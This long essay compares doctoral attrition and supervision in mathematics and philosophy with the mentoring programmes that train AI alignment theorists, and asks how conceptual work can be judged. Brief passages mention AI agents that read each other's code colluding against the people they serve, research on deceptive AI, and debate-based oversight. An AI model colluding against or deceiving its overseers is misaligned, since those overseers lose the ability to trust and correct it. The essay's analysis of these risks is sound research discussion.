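Mathematicians who leave tend to leave early. According to Council of Graduate Schools figures published by Inside Higher Ed, 30.7% of doctoral students in mathematics and the physical sciences who started in 1992 had left within four years, compared with 18.5% in the humanities. The Council notes that its "1992" group includes everyone who entered over three academic years. For those who entered from 1998, the gap was smaller, with 24.7% leaving mathematics and the physical sciences and 18.2% leaving the humanities. Sowell hoped that universities' efforts to keep students were working,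 but he couldn't explain why the humanities had hardly changed.

Humanities students seemed to fare better than science students in the first four years, but after ten years 55% of science students had finished, compared with 49% in the humanities. Humanities students were much more likely to still be working on their degrees partway through that period, and only 29% had finished after seven years.

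Bowen and Rudenstine worked out where students drop out. Of the students who entered doctoral programs in six subjects at the ten universities they studied between 1972 and 1976, 87% reached the second year. About 80% of those completed everything except the dissertation, and 81% of those finished it, so about 56% of entrants completed the degree. Among students who had only the dissertation left, about 90% finished it in mathematics and physics, compared with 75% in English, history and political science. At the University of Pennsylvania, one humanities department had lost 54% of its students after six years and 79% after ten, whereas the natural sciences lost almost nobody after the sixth year.

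American mathematics departments set their hardest exams in the first two years, which partly explains the early departures. People with some graduate training in a science can also get well-paid jobs without a doctorate. Students of English or philosophy may have less reason to leave in the second year, and may finish the coursework without a thesis topic.

Leaving late is much worse than leaving early. Forty students who leave after two years each have spent 80 years in total, while forty who leave after seven have spent 280. At Berkeley, 83% of the students who left in the first three years had earned a master's degree. Someone who leaves in the eighth year has usually had that degree for years, and has also taken up a good deal of an advisor's attention and perhaps one of the advisor's better problems.

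But early departures are based on little evidence. A first-year mathematics student has mostly attended lectures and prepared for exams, and Harvard's mathematicians don't think passing those exams early predicts a good dissertation. If a student leaves at that point, both the student and the department may never find out whether the student could do research.

### Why they leave

Abbe Herzig, who studies mathematics education, thinks this lack of contact with research is itself a reason students leave. Herzig (2002), in *Where have all the students gone?*, argues that students must take part in authentic mathematical activity to finish the doctorate. They need to do some of what mathematicians do, as well as copy down what others have done. Moore's students did little besides this kind of activity from their second day of class.

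*'Slaughtering this beautiful math'* (Herzig, 2004) describes a department that 199 students entered between 1983 and 1987. Ten years later, 98 had finished, 98 had left and three were still enrolled. Herzig interviewed students and faculty there in 1999 and 2000, including six women. The women remembered lecturers rushing through one lemma after another, without explaining where the material was leading, while the class copied everything down. One algebra course had at most two homework assignments in a semester. A professor advised one woman against taking an algebra course she wanted to take, and when she later asked him a question, he told her she should have known more algebra.

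The students had expected more attention once they passed their exams, but at least one didn't get it. When she was close to finishing, a professor who had heard her give a talk startled her by suggesting that they discuss her work. Another woman called the department an "old white guys' club" in which she saw no place for herself. *Women Belonging in the Social Worlds of Graduate Mathematics* treats belonging as part of learning the subject, and argues that students who lack access to mathematical knowledge, to mathematicians' practices or to a sense of belonging are less likely to stay.

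Six women in one department are too few to establish what makes people leave. The one who was surprised by the professor's interest was about to finish, so neglect doesn't drive everyone out. Herzig also cites a 1983 survey of 459 graduate students at one university. Those who earned the doctorate had 3.4 times the odds of having been treated as a junior colleague by at least one male professor, compared with those who didn't. She points out that people who left early had less time to get to know anyone. Professors may also take more interest in students who are already doing well.

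Humanities students had different complaints. In the 1980s Maresi Nerad and Joseph Cerny interviewed Berkeley students from history, English, French and sociology about why they had left. These students had over-prepared for their oral exams, then spent one or two years looking for a dissertation topic, and then written alone. Many said the faculty had not helped them with the exams, grant applications or writing. Most people who left Berkeley did so before they became official candidates, so those who left while writing a dissertation were not typical, but they were probably the ones an advisor could most easily have helped.

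Money matters too, though it isn't the whole explanation. Bowen and Rudenstine found that science students still finished more often than humanities students when both had fellowships, which they attributed largely to clearer requirements and closer supervision in science programmes. When the Council of Graduate Schools asked 1,406 new PhDs what had helped them finish, they most often named financial support, advising and family. But the Council didn't ask people who had left, and they may have had just as much of all three.

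Changing a programme and seeing whether more people finish would be more convincing. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation tried this in the 1990s. It gave more than $80 million to departments in the humanities and some related social sciences at ten universities, to improve funding and get departments to reform their programmes. Ehrenberg, Zuckerman and colleagues reported in *Educating Scholars* (2010) that attrition and time to degree fell modestly compared with departments outside the scheme. Part of the improvement came from admitting fewer and stronger students, so it wasn't all due to better advising and clearer expectations. Adding a few progress meetings would probably have only a small effect on attrition.

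### What the finishers get

Many students also leave because they don't expect to get an academic job, and that expectation seems reasonable. NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* covers 811 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in 2024. At graduation, 41% had a postdoc (a temporary research or training post), 27% had another kind of job and 30% were still looking. Only about 43 of them, or 5%, had a tenure-track post, which can become permanent.

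In philosophy and religious studies, 22% had a postdoc, 47% had another job and 27% were still looking, according to NCSES's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex and major field*. About 60 of these 547 people, or 11%, had a tenure-track post. Mathematicians normally do a postdoc first, so this doesn't mean that philosophers have better prospects. Some of those still looking will have found a position soon after they filled in the form.

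Academic hiring of new mathematicians has barely grown in 20 years. In 2004, NCSES counted 350 new doctorate recipients in mathematics and statistics with jobs other than postdocs, of whom 256 were going to work in academia. In 2024 it counted 675, of whom 260 were going into academia. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (NCSES, 2026) reports that the share of new doctorate recipients in these subjects with any definite job or postdoc fell by 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. That fall came before the worries about AI that young mathematicians described in 2026.

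Willard and Jennings found that, of the people who earned philosophy doctorates between 2012 and 2021, 38% had permanent academic jobs at the time of the study, another 38% had temporary ones and 15% worked outside academia. These figures cover only graduates, so a student deciding whether to start also has to allow for the chance of not finishing. An average programme produced 40 graduates in those years, of whom about 15 got permanent academic posts. If 11% of students leave, about 45 started, and one in three of them got a permanent post. If 36% leave, about 63 started, and only about one in four did. The real gap between such programmes may be wider, because those that keep more of their students may also be better at placing them.

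### Selection or waste?

Some attrition is useful. Nobody can reliably tell from an undergraduate record who will be able to do research, and Brown has warned for more than 50 years that people with satisfactory grades may turn out not to be ready for it. A student who discovers this after 18 months, takes a master's degree and goes to work in finance has not obviously lost anything.

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain all attrition. The University of California's philosophy programmes admit about 10% of applicants and still seem to lose around 30% of those who come, so careless admissions are probably not to blame. In Sowell's data, 59% of men and 52% of women in mathematics and the physical sciences finished within ten years, whereas in the humanities 47% of men and 52% of women did. If only ability determined who left, universities would have to be admitting weaker women than men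 in the sciences and weaker men than women in the humanities. It is more likely that some capable people leave because of how departments treat them or because of other things in their lives.

Late departures give the most reason to suspect a problem with the department. A department that takes seven years to discover that a student can't write a dissertation is very bad at selection, even if its eventual judgment of the student is correct.

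An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose a department takes 200 new students and gives a random half of them a small research project in the first year and an advisor who meets them weekly. Of the 100 students without this help, 50 finish, and of the 100 with it, 60 do. Readers who don't know which group each thesis came from then mark every thesis out of ten. If both groups average 7, the ten extra theses were about as good as the rest, and the department had been losing students it should have kept. If the helped group averages 6.5, the ten extra theses must have averaged only 4, assuming the help made no difference to the theses of the 50 who would have finished anyway, and those ten students would probably have done better to leave.

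Few departments have 200 new students a year, so many would need several years to reach that number. A department could start with a smaller study, giving outside readers the second-year papers of students who left in their fifth year or later, mixed with those of students who finished. If the readers couldn't tell the two groups apart, the department would have trouble claiming that it had lost only its weaker students. It still wouldn't know how many had left because they found something they preferred to do. Those students may be no worse off for leaving, even if philosophy is.

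## How are alignment theorists mentored today?

Unlike doctoral departments, organisations that train alignment theorists usually have only about three months to decide whether to keep supporting someone. Most of these organisations operate outside universities, though some theorists take ordinary doctorates and others teach themselves.

### Ten weeks with a mentor

The largest programme is MATS, which trains people in many areas of AI safety. *Summer 2026* describes MATS's biggest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley. They submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a closing symposium. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager who helps with planning and obstacles.

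Theory is one of seven tracks at MATS. For autumn 2026, MATS wanted theorists who could cope with problems where finding the right formal definition is part of the work. One mentor, Abram Demski, studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. By default, he meets each fellow one-on-one for an hour a week and holds a two-hour weekly group meeting. He tries to settle on a topic by the second week, which leaves about eight weeks to work on it.

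Demski thinks an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Someone who scored 5 out of 10 in both would get 25, while someone who scored 9 in one and 2 in the other would get 18. A good mathematician with no philosophy may not see which theorems are useful, and a good philosopher with almost no mathematics may be unable to check a proof.

Other theory fellows join the Alignment Research Center, a small Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. They meet with a mentor for one to three hours a week and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning what those researchers do. Each fellow chooses a project with their mentor, but it must serve the Center's goals.

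Theory fellows produce papers, technical reports or formal results, and MATS expects many of them to keep refining these after the programme ends. According to a MATS announcement (2026), over 80% of fellows get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. On the summer page, however, the figure is roughly 80% of those who apply for one, so the share of all fellows may be lower. In August MATS (2026) also opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months, reasoning that foundational problems often take years of sustained work.

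MATS has trained more than 630 researchers, who have coauthored over 215 papers. It reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. These figures cover every track, so they don't show how the theorists did.

### Programmes for mathematicians and people from other fields

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, recruits researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, mostly during or after a doctorate. PIBBSS (2026) planned for about 20 fellows to spend November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, each with a dedicated mentor, and to present their projects at a symposium. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a director of MATS describes most of the research PIBBSS supports as basic work, some of which is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than the director expects.

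The 2024 cohort had twelve fellows. Magdalena Wache completed a paper on the mathematics of cause and effect between different levels of description. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the statistical theory behind one approach to understanding neural networks, and may later supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave at least 7 out of 10, but the mentors were partly rating their own work.

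The PIBBSS organisers had been less happy with the first cohort, in 2022. They thought 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but too little of it was written up in time for others to use. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have drawn criticism sooner.

Iliad concentrates on mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a month of taught courses in London, scheduled three times in 2026, and a three-month mentored research fellowship run with Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). People who do well on the courses can move on to the fellowship. Mathematicians with a doctorate can also apply for two-year research posts that PrincInt offers with the Fields Institute in Toronto.

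Dovetail, which is much smaller, works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent with goals. Its first fellowship, which began in late 2024, had four fellows and one mentor. They published four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The mentor concluded that it takes about three months just to get people up to speed.

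The fellows were mostly part-time, though. By mid-February, Dovetail had paid them about $24,000 at $25 an hour, or about 240 hours each, the equivalent of six full-time weeks. In its next announcement, Dovetail (2025) accordingly allowed about six weeks for getting up to speed. It offered four to six people ten weeks of paid work, with a possible extension to a year, and asked for some kind of write-up at the end.

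The announcement also listed research problems, as a mathematics advisor might. One concerned a theorem that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Dovetail suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. Dovetail later advertised a closing talk by one fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, who had extended the theorem in other directions, to agents that behave partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

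Dovetail's mentor thinks it is mostly a mistake for alignment researchers to publish so little in academic journals, whereas the PIBBSS organisers wanted quicker forum posts. Both may be right, since a forum post gets criticism within days, but mainly from people who already share the forum's assumptions.

### Doctorates and working alone

Some doctoral students work on theory related to alignment with an ordinary academic advisor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Kiriaki Fragkia, who studies how AI might affect learning and decision-making among many agents. Her advisor at Carnegie Mellon University is the computer scientist Maria-Florina Balcan, and the fellowship supplements her doctorate. Such students write a normal thesis over several years. Their completion rates would be hard to compile because they are scattered across departments.

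Independent study has no fixed length, mentor or required output. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, says the program accepts about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejects are very capable but have no better option, since independent research is worse for them. Some fellows also work alone after the program. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

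Independent researchers aren't necessarily free to pursue new ideas. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* suggested in 2024 that funders would rather have them contribute to established approaches than invent their own.

### Refine

Conjecture designed Refine to produce inventors. The programme ran from August to October 2022, and Conjecture chose its five participants for their resourcefulness and unusual ideas. To keep them from absorbing a specialist's assumptions, Conjecture gave them a single mentor, the organiser, a generalist who was supposed to see the merits and faults of almost any approach.

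Conjecture planned two weeks of study, mostly on how sciences make progress, followed by ten weeks of proposing ideas. The participant and mentor would discuss the assumptions behind each idea, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw a way to improve it, the participant would keep working on it; otherwise, the participant would write it up and start on another. Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

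The Refine programme aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser scored the result 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing ideas of their own, but not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

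He was pleased with much else. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main online forum, and met many other researchers. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply, though some participants had already been working on it when they arrived. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

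The organiser blamed the failure on not pursuing the target hard enough. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Everyone it chose also needed to improve in at least one important respect, such as coping with the strain of independent work or generating ideas. The sessions consisted mostly of feedback and discussion of two theoretical frameworks the organiser favoured, so even a generalist mentor had a point of view to pass on. He came to think participants should have started with an overview of existing research, explicit exercises and a determined attempt to find flaws in models of alignment.

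He also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, for them to answer later. He thought this might make sense if there were plenty of time, but he had his own plan for tackling the question, so Conjecture decided not to run a second cohort.

In a later online discussion, one commenter thought it a bit harsh to judge Refine only by whether it had produced new directions, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely do so and would more often produce variations on existing approaches. Another proposed asking whether established researchers thought the participants were on their way to promising new directions. Both thought three months was too short, although a longer programme would demand more of whoever ran it.

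The arithmetic supports the complaint about harshness. Suppose each participant had a one-in-ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkable for a three-month programme. All five would still fail 59% of the time. If the chance were one in two, they would all fail only 3% of the time. So the score is good evidence that Refine didn't work for most people, but weak evidence against a smaller but worthwhile effect.

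### AFFINE

Mateusz Bagiński, a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, created AFFINE, a seminar whose participants didn't have to produce any research. Thirty people spent 28 April to 28 May 2026 at a chateau in the Czech countryside, studying how to align AI far more capable than people. The seminar is based on the view that the field still lacks the concepts to state its central problems properly. Newcomers who must produce results within months have to accept somebody else's framing and solve a small problem within it. The organisers also expect AI to keep getting better at well-specified problems, which would leave people to find the right questions.

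The participants were told that nobody would judge their output, but they found this hard to believe and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them to work on ambitious theory and to avoid anything on which they could make significant progress in a month.

At AFFINE, participants learned mostly from one another. An app let them list topics they were willing to explain and book sessions with others. AFFINE thinks that there are too few good mentors for everyone to have one, that following a mentor discourages initiative, and that teaching a subject forces people to reorganise what they know. It still had 19 mentors, some only visiting, who gave talks, workshops and individual advice.

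Johannes Mayer had criticised the plan months earlier, in a comment on AFFINE's funding appeal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He thought the plan contained no model of how people become good at alignment research. In his experience as a teacher, newcomers avoid the real problem by reading or doing mathematics, because linear algebra may be hard "but at least the path is clear". Bagiński replied that people first need to learn which approaches fail and why. He promised to put a lot of effort into teaching research skills too, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer was later one of the mentors.

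A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its long-term effect on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

The last figure is the most informative because it concerns something people did. The others are weak evidence that anyone became a better theorist. Long-term effects can't be known after a month, and people who have enjoyed themselves among new friends tend to think they learned a lot. AFFINE reported no test of what participants understood before and after. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic, yet its organiser thought none of them had reached the target. AFFINE's organisers warn against taking the numbers seriously and admit they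 can't measure whether people thought freely, which is what they most wanted.

AFFINE says it is planning a second seminar for January and would like to start a longer fellowship. It originally planned to support about ten of the participants for another 11 months, and even then it did not count on promising research.

### Are there enough mentors?

Organisers have complained about a shortage of mentors for years. After 2022, PIBBSS considered relying less on mentors and more on research managers and discussion among fellows. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others was holding back AI safety organisations. It added that AI was making the problem worse by raising the standard newcomers have to meet.

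MATS can find 100 mentors for 120 fellows, but most of its tracks have nothing to do with theory, and an hour a week is a small commitment. In conceptual work, the same people are involved in more than one program. Demski mentors for both MATS and AFFINE. Kosoy, who agreed to judge Refine's results, also mentored for AFFINE, as did Linda Linsefors, who had been one of Refine's five participants.

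The shortage also means that some mentors have produced little research themselves. Dovetail's mentor admitted that they had produced no result in three years of research and couldn't keep up with four fellows on four different projects. An easy improvement, which the mentor also proposed, would be to give fellows related problems, so that they can help one another and one person can follow all the projects.

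Organisers disagree about whether more mentors would solve the problem. MATS treats the shortage of mentors as the main constraint, whereas Refine and AFFINE were designed partly to protect newcomers from a single mentor's influence. But after its first month, AFFINE wants every participant in future seminars to have a specific mentor to turn to, so its organisers don't seem convinced that peers are enough.

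### What would have happened anyway?

None of these programmes appears to have published long-run results against a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes it examined. But only 46% of MATS alumni answered the survey, which combined those who thought the programme had "possibly" changed their outcome with those who answered "probably". *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 replies from 2025, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

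Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships. In January 2024 he asked for someone to find out how many of them would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as the audit's author can tell, nobody has tried to find out.

MATS is well placed to try, because it turns away so many strong applicants. It could follow the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, or choose between borderline applicants by lottery. If 75% of the fellows and 70% of those who lost the lottery were working in the field five years later, the fellowship would have made a difference to about one fellow in 20. If only 30% of those who lost were working in the field, it would have made a difference to nearly half. For theorists, the study would also need experienced readers to compare the two groups' research without knowing who had been a fellow, because staying in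 the field doesn't show that someone's ideas are good.

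## Which conditions of these doctorates does alignment theory lack?

Alignment theorists lack most of the conditions that doctoral students in mathematics and philosophy can take for granted. Funders could supply some of these fairly quickly by paying for more time and longer contracts. But they can't easily buy reliable judgments of whether a theorist's ideas are good, and without those judgments it is hard to know which problems to set or whom to trust as a mentor.

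| Condition | Mathematics and philosophy | Alignment theory | How much the gap matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Three to eight years | About three months, often with an extension | A lot for beginners, less for people with a doctorate |
| Secure pay | Several years of funding for students, permanent posts for nearly all mathematics advisors | Often grants and short fellowships | Moderately |
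| Graded problems | Advisors know many that suit beginners | A few lists, mostly untried | Moderately |
| Verdicts | Proofs in mathematics, critics' objections in philosophy | Proofs, but little agreement on definitions | Most of all |
| Shared literature | Textbooks and established journals | Forum posts, preprints and conference papers | Moderately |
| Senior researchers | Many, spread over many departments | A small group who fill several roles | A lot |
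| Outside examiners | A committee, or in Britain someone from another university | Occasional outside judges and a new journal | A lot |

### Time and pay

Protected time lets a doctoral student fail for months without having to leave. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes many such failures by Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. When he arrived at Princeton in 2006, his advisor, Peter Sarnak, gave him a long reading list. After eight months Tsimerman begged for a problem, which he solved. Sarnak then gave him a series of very hard ones. Tsimerman would think about each for a few months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him the next. Sarnak wanted him to learn what makes hard problems hard, which he thought people learn best by failing and trying again.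 One of these problems, the André–Oort conjecture, led to Tsimerman's thesis, and in 2021 he and two collaborators posted a full proof.

Tsimerman's reading alone lasted about as long as three MATS programmes. An extension of 6 to 12 months gives a fellow time to fail a few times, but someone who fails at everything in the first ten weeks may have trouble getting an extension. The lack of time matters less for people who already have a doctorate and have been through such failures before. Tsimerman was an unusual student who finished his first degree at 18, so his case is weak evidence about how much time most people need.

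Secure pay matters to advisors as well as students. As the AMS explains, mathematics advisors give away problems they could have solved and published themselves, and nearly all of them have tenure. A mentor whose next grant depends on results has a reason to keep the best problems. AI companies can offer mentors steady salaries, but they can decide what their staff work on. Slow work is also hard on people's confidence. Conjecture worried in 2022 that conceptual researchers may look like failures for years and that constant evaluation is corrosive, so the organiser of its programme tried to avoid judging participants while it ran.

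### Problems for beginners

A gentle problem lets a mathematics student find out within months whether they can do research. Aiden Ament tried to provide something similar in alignment by organising a weekend at the University of California, Los Angeles, where 15 people, ten of them undergraduates, worked in pairs on a list of ready-made theoretical problems. The problems came from an application form that had drawn about 15 answers, so the weekend very roughly doubled the number of people who had seriously tried them in the past year. The participants recommended it highly, but many said the narrow questions had kept them from the topics that really interested them.

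*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) is a list for professional mathematicians, sorted by field. Each part ends with at least one open problem that someone with no experience of AI safety could start on. One of these problems concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

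Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each is waiting to prove something about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gets them out:

1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ will be true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional statement.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ", they also prove φ itself.
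4. So a proof of φ exists, and both FairBots cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, so it must stop at proofs of some length k. Two copies still cooperate if k is large enough, and Levine asks how large that is. A beginner could start by programming two simple agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. The student could then look for an explicit threshold for one system of axioms. The full problem is to find how much longer proofs must get in general. A mathematics advisor would like this problem because a student who fails at a later stage still has the earlier results.

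Levine has also set up a public collection of such problems. In a comment on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a July 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, he says the AI models Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it. So alignment theory may soon have plenty of problems, but somebody still has to judge which are worth solving. Another commenter thought that many alignment problems are too hard or not yet well defined. For instance, researchers want a theory of what would follow if some false mathematical statement were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about that, someone has to decide what properties the theory should have, which is a philosophical question.

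### What a correct proof leaves open

Researchers have checked results like the FairBots' cooperation in Lean, so nobody needs to take it on trust. But the theorem is about programs that can read and reason about each other's code, and future AI systems may not resemble them. Checking the proof also does not establish whether their cooperation would be good for people. Levine points out that AI agents who understand each other this well could collude against the people they are supposed to work for.

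Even when people know what they want to prove, the formal statement can fail to express it. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an AI agent translating a proof from an AI-written paper into Isabelle, a language similar to Lean. Human reviewers found several places where the formal theorems did not match the paper's claims. For example, the formal version was supposed to cover any order of processing but covered only one fixed order. The reviewers pointed this out repeatedly, but the final version still had the error.

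Those reviewers could at least compare the theorems with a paper. A theorist who defines "goal" or "correction" is trying to match an idea that nobody has stated precisely, so they must defend the definition by argument, as a philosopher would.

### Can anyone evaluate conceptual work?

Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, is fairly pessimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) about how well people judge such arguments. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research has a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. In most sciences, people can run experiments or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research they can do neither, so they reach a view by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer. This category is narrower than conceptual alignment work because it excludes anything a proof can settle.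 It includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and much of the work on what agency is or how to align systems that don't exist yet.

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating this kind of research, because their disagreements last so long. He accepts that philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers, but he still finds that much disagreement worrying. Alignment researchers seem worse off, since he says they disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

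*Can we safely automate alignment research* also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, where readers challenged it in the comments. One thought the essay underrated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both figures. To explain the difference, somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something other than what the experimenters thought.

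Carlsmith replied that he was classifying research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Once someone suggests that the two experiments measured different things, further experiments can test the suggestion. By the same standard, Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but not conceptual research, because people could check it against observations.

The commenter answered that you can check an insight once you have it, but you can't check that nothing is missing. If you ask an AI model whether a paper lacks a key idea and it names one, you can usually see whether it is right, but you learn much less if it answers that the paper looks good. Similarly, when a human mentor finds a counterexample to a student's definition, it shows that the definition is wrong, but a mentor who finds none may just have the same blind spot as the student.

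Another commenter argued that scientists abandon bad ideas because people with good judgment can keep gathering evidence until everyone else gives in, while in philosophy bad ideas persist and the people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves. This is too harsh on philosophers, most of whom can recognise a good counterexample to their own views, but it describes a real risk for alignment theory. If nobody can tell which ideas are good, a field may choose its mentors for their confidence or fame, and those mentors will then choose the next generation.

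There is some evidence that people can judge arguments better than they can judge conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and rated how well each one worked. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
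2. Everything Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim, an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise is implicitly moral, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters scored that one 0.95, 1 and 1. People could agree about both critiques and still disagree about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

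This case is unusually clear, though Cooper and colleagues are also a small group who work on similar questions, and Cooper gave about two-thirds of the ratings. When raters disagreed strongly, they discussed it and could add a revised rating. Still, they did roughly what a good philosophy seminar does, partly with arguments about AI safety. Alignment theorists could get verdicts of this kind if they had enough competent critics.

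Philosophers, however, can be wrong for a long time without doing much harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that science progresses despite poor individual judgment because later work corrects the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905, but the mistake hurt nobody in the meantime. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after someone has deployed the system. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is mainly about research by AI agents, but human theorists face the same difficulty. The lack of verdicts therefore matters more in alignment theory than in philosophy, where it has always been normal.

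### Critics, literature and examiners

A large community of critics helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If they all learned the subject from the same mentor and overlook the same things, the chance may be close to 30%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that evidence of an AI system's safety can have the same problem, because researchers who share assumptions and methods tend to make the same mistakes.

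In alignment, even finding three critics can be hard. *An Alignment Journal*, a post by the founders of a new journal for the field, says that online forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. Reviewers at mathematics and philosophy journals can assess a paper properly but often don't know why its question matters for alignment, and reviewers at machine-learning conferences tend to prefer short-term improvements in what models can do.

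Alignment theory's literature is scattered over the same places. Doctoral students can learn from a shared literature what others have established and which ideas have failed. Because alignment theory's literature is small, newcomers can reach open questions quickly. Conjecture thought in 2022 that the field had more breadth than depth, and that people needed only a few key ideas to start. But a researcher who abandons a definition after six months may never write down why, and someone else can then spend another six months on it.

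*The Alignment Journal*, the founders' 2026 announcement of the journal's editors and scope, asks for this kind of record. It invites counterexamples, refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the author can explain the failure. The journal will also publish purely conceptual work if the argument is "precise enough to be wrong". That is a good standard for students too, because a critic can't test a claim that nothing could count against.

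The journal's founders planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks. A reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The founders tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of a 2025 conference. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterwards. If that happens at the journal, authors will get objections but not much of the back-and-forth that teaches philosophy students how to answer them.

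Reviewers could also partly fill the role of outside examiners, who protect a student from an advisor's blind spots. But the journal has ties to the people who train theorists. Its parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, also runs the PIBBSS fellowship, and one of its senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy, was involved in both AFFINE and Refine. British universities would not let an advisor examine their own student, and following the same rule in a field this small takes deliberate effort. The founders plan to recruit reviewers from neighbouring subjects, and editors will typically invite at most one of the reviewers an author suggests. The journal had only begun inviting selected papers when it announced its editors, so it has no record yet to judge it by.

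More senior researchers would help with all of this, both by giving students more meetings and by letting advisors introduce them to other experts. In 2010, Sarnak invited his former student Jonathan Pila to Princeton to explain his paper, which took a new approach to the André–Oort conjecture. Sarnak let Tsimerman, who was near the end of his doctorate, sit in. Tsimerman's thesis combined Pila's methods with his own. An advisor can do this only if there are other experts to invite and the advisor can tell that their work is good.

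### The case against the comparison

Alignment theorists can sometimes test their ideas on real systems, an advantage over philosophers and most pure mathematicians. Carlsmith notes that questions about deceptive AI and about how people could supervise very capable systems were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now study them on actual models. For example, one proposal has two AI systems debate a question in front of a person. Researchers can assign one system the true answer and the other a false one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. They can run such experiments much faster than biologists can run theirs, and can look inside the models. On this view, a doctorate in theoretical physics or computer science, where theory and experiment correct each other, might be a better precedent.

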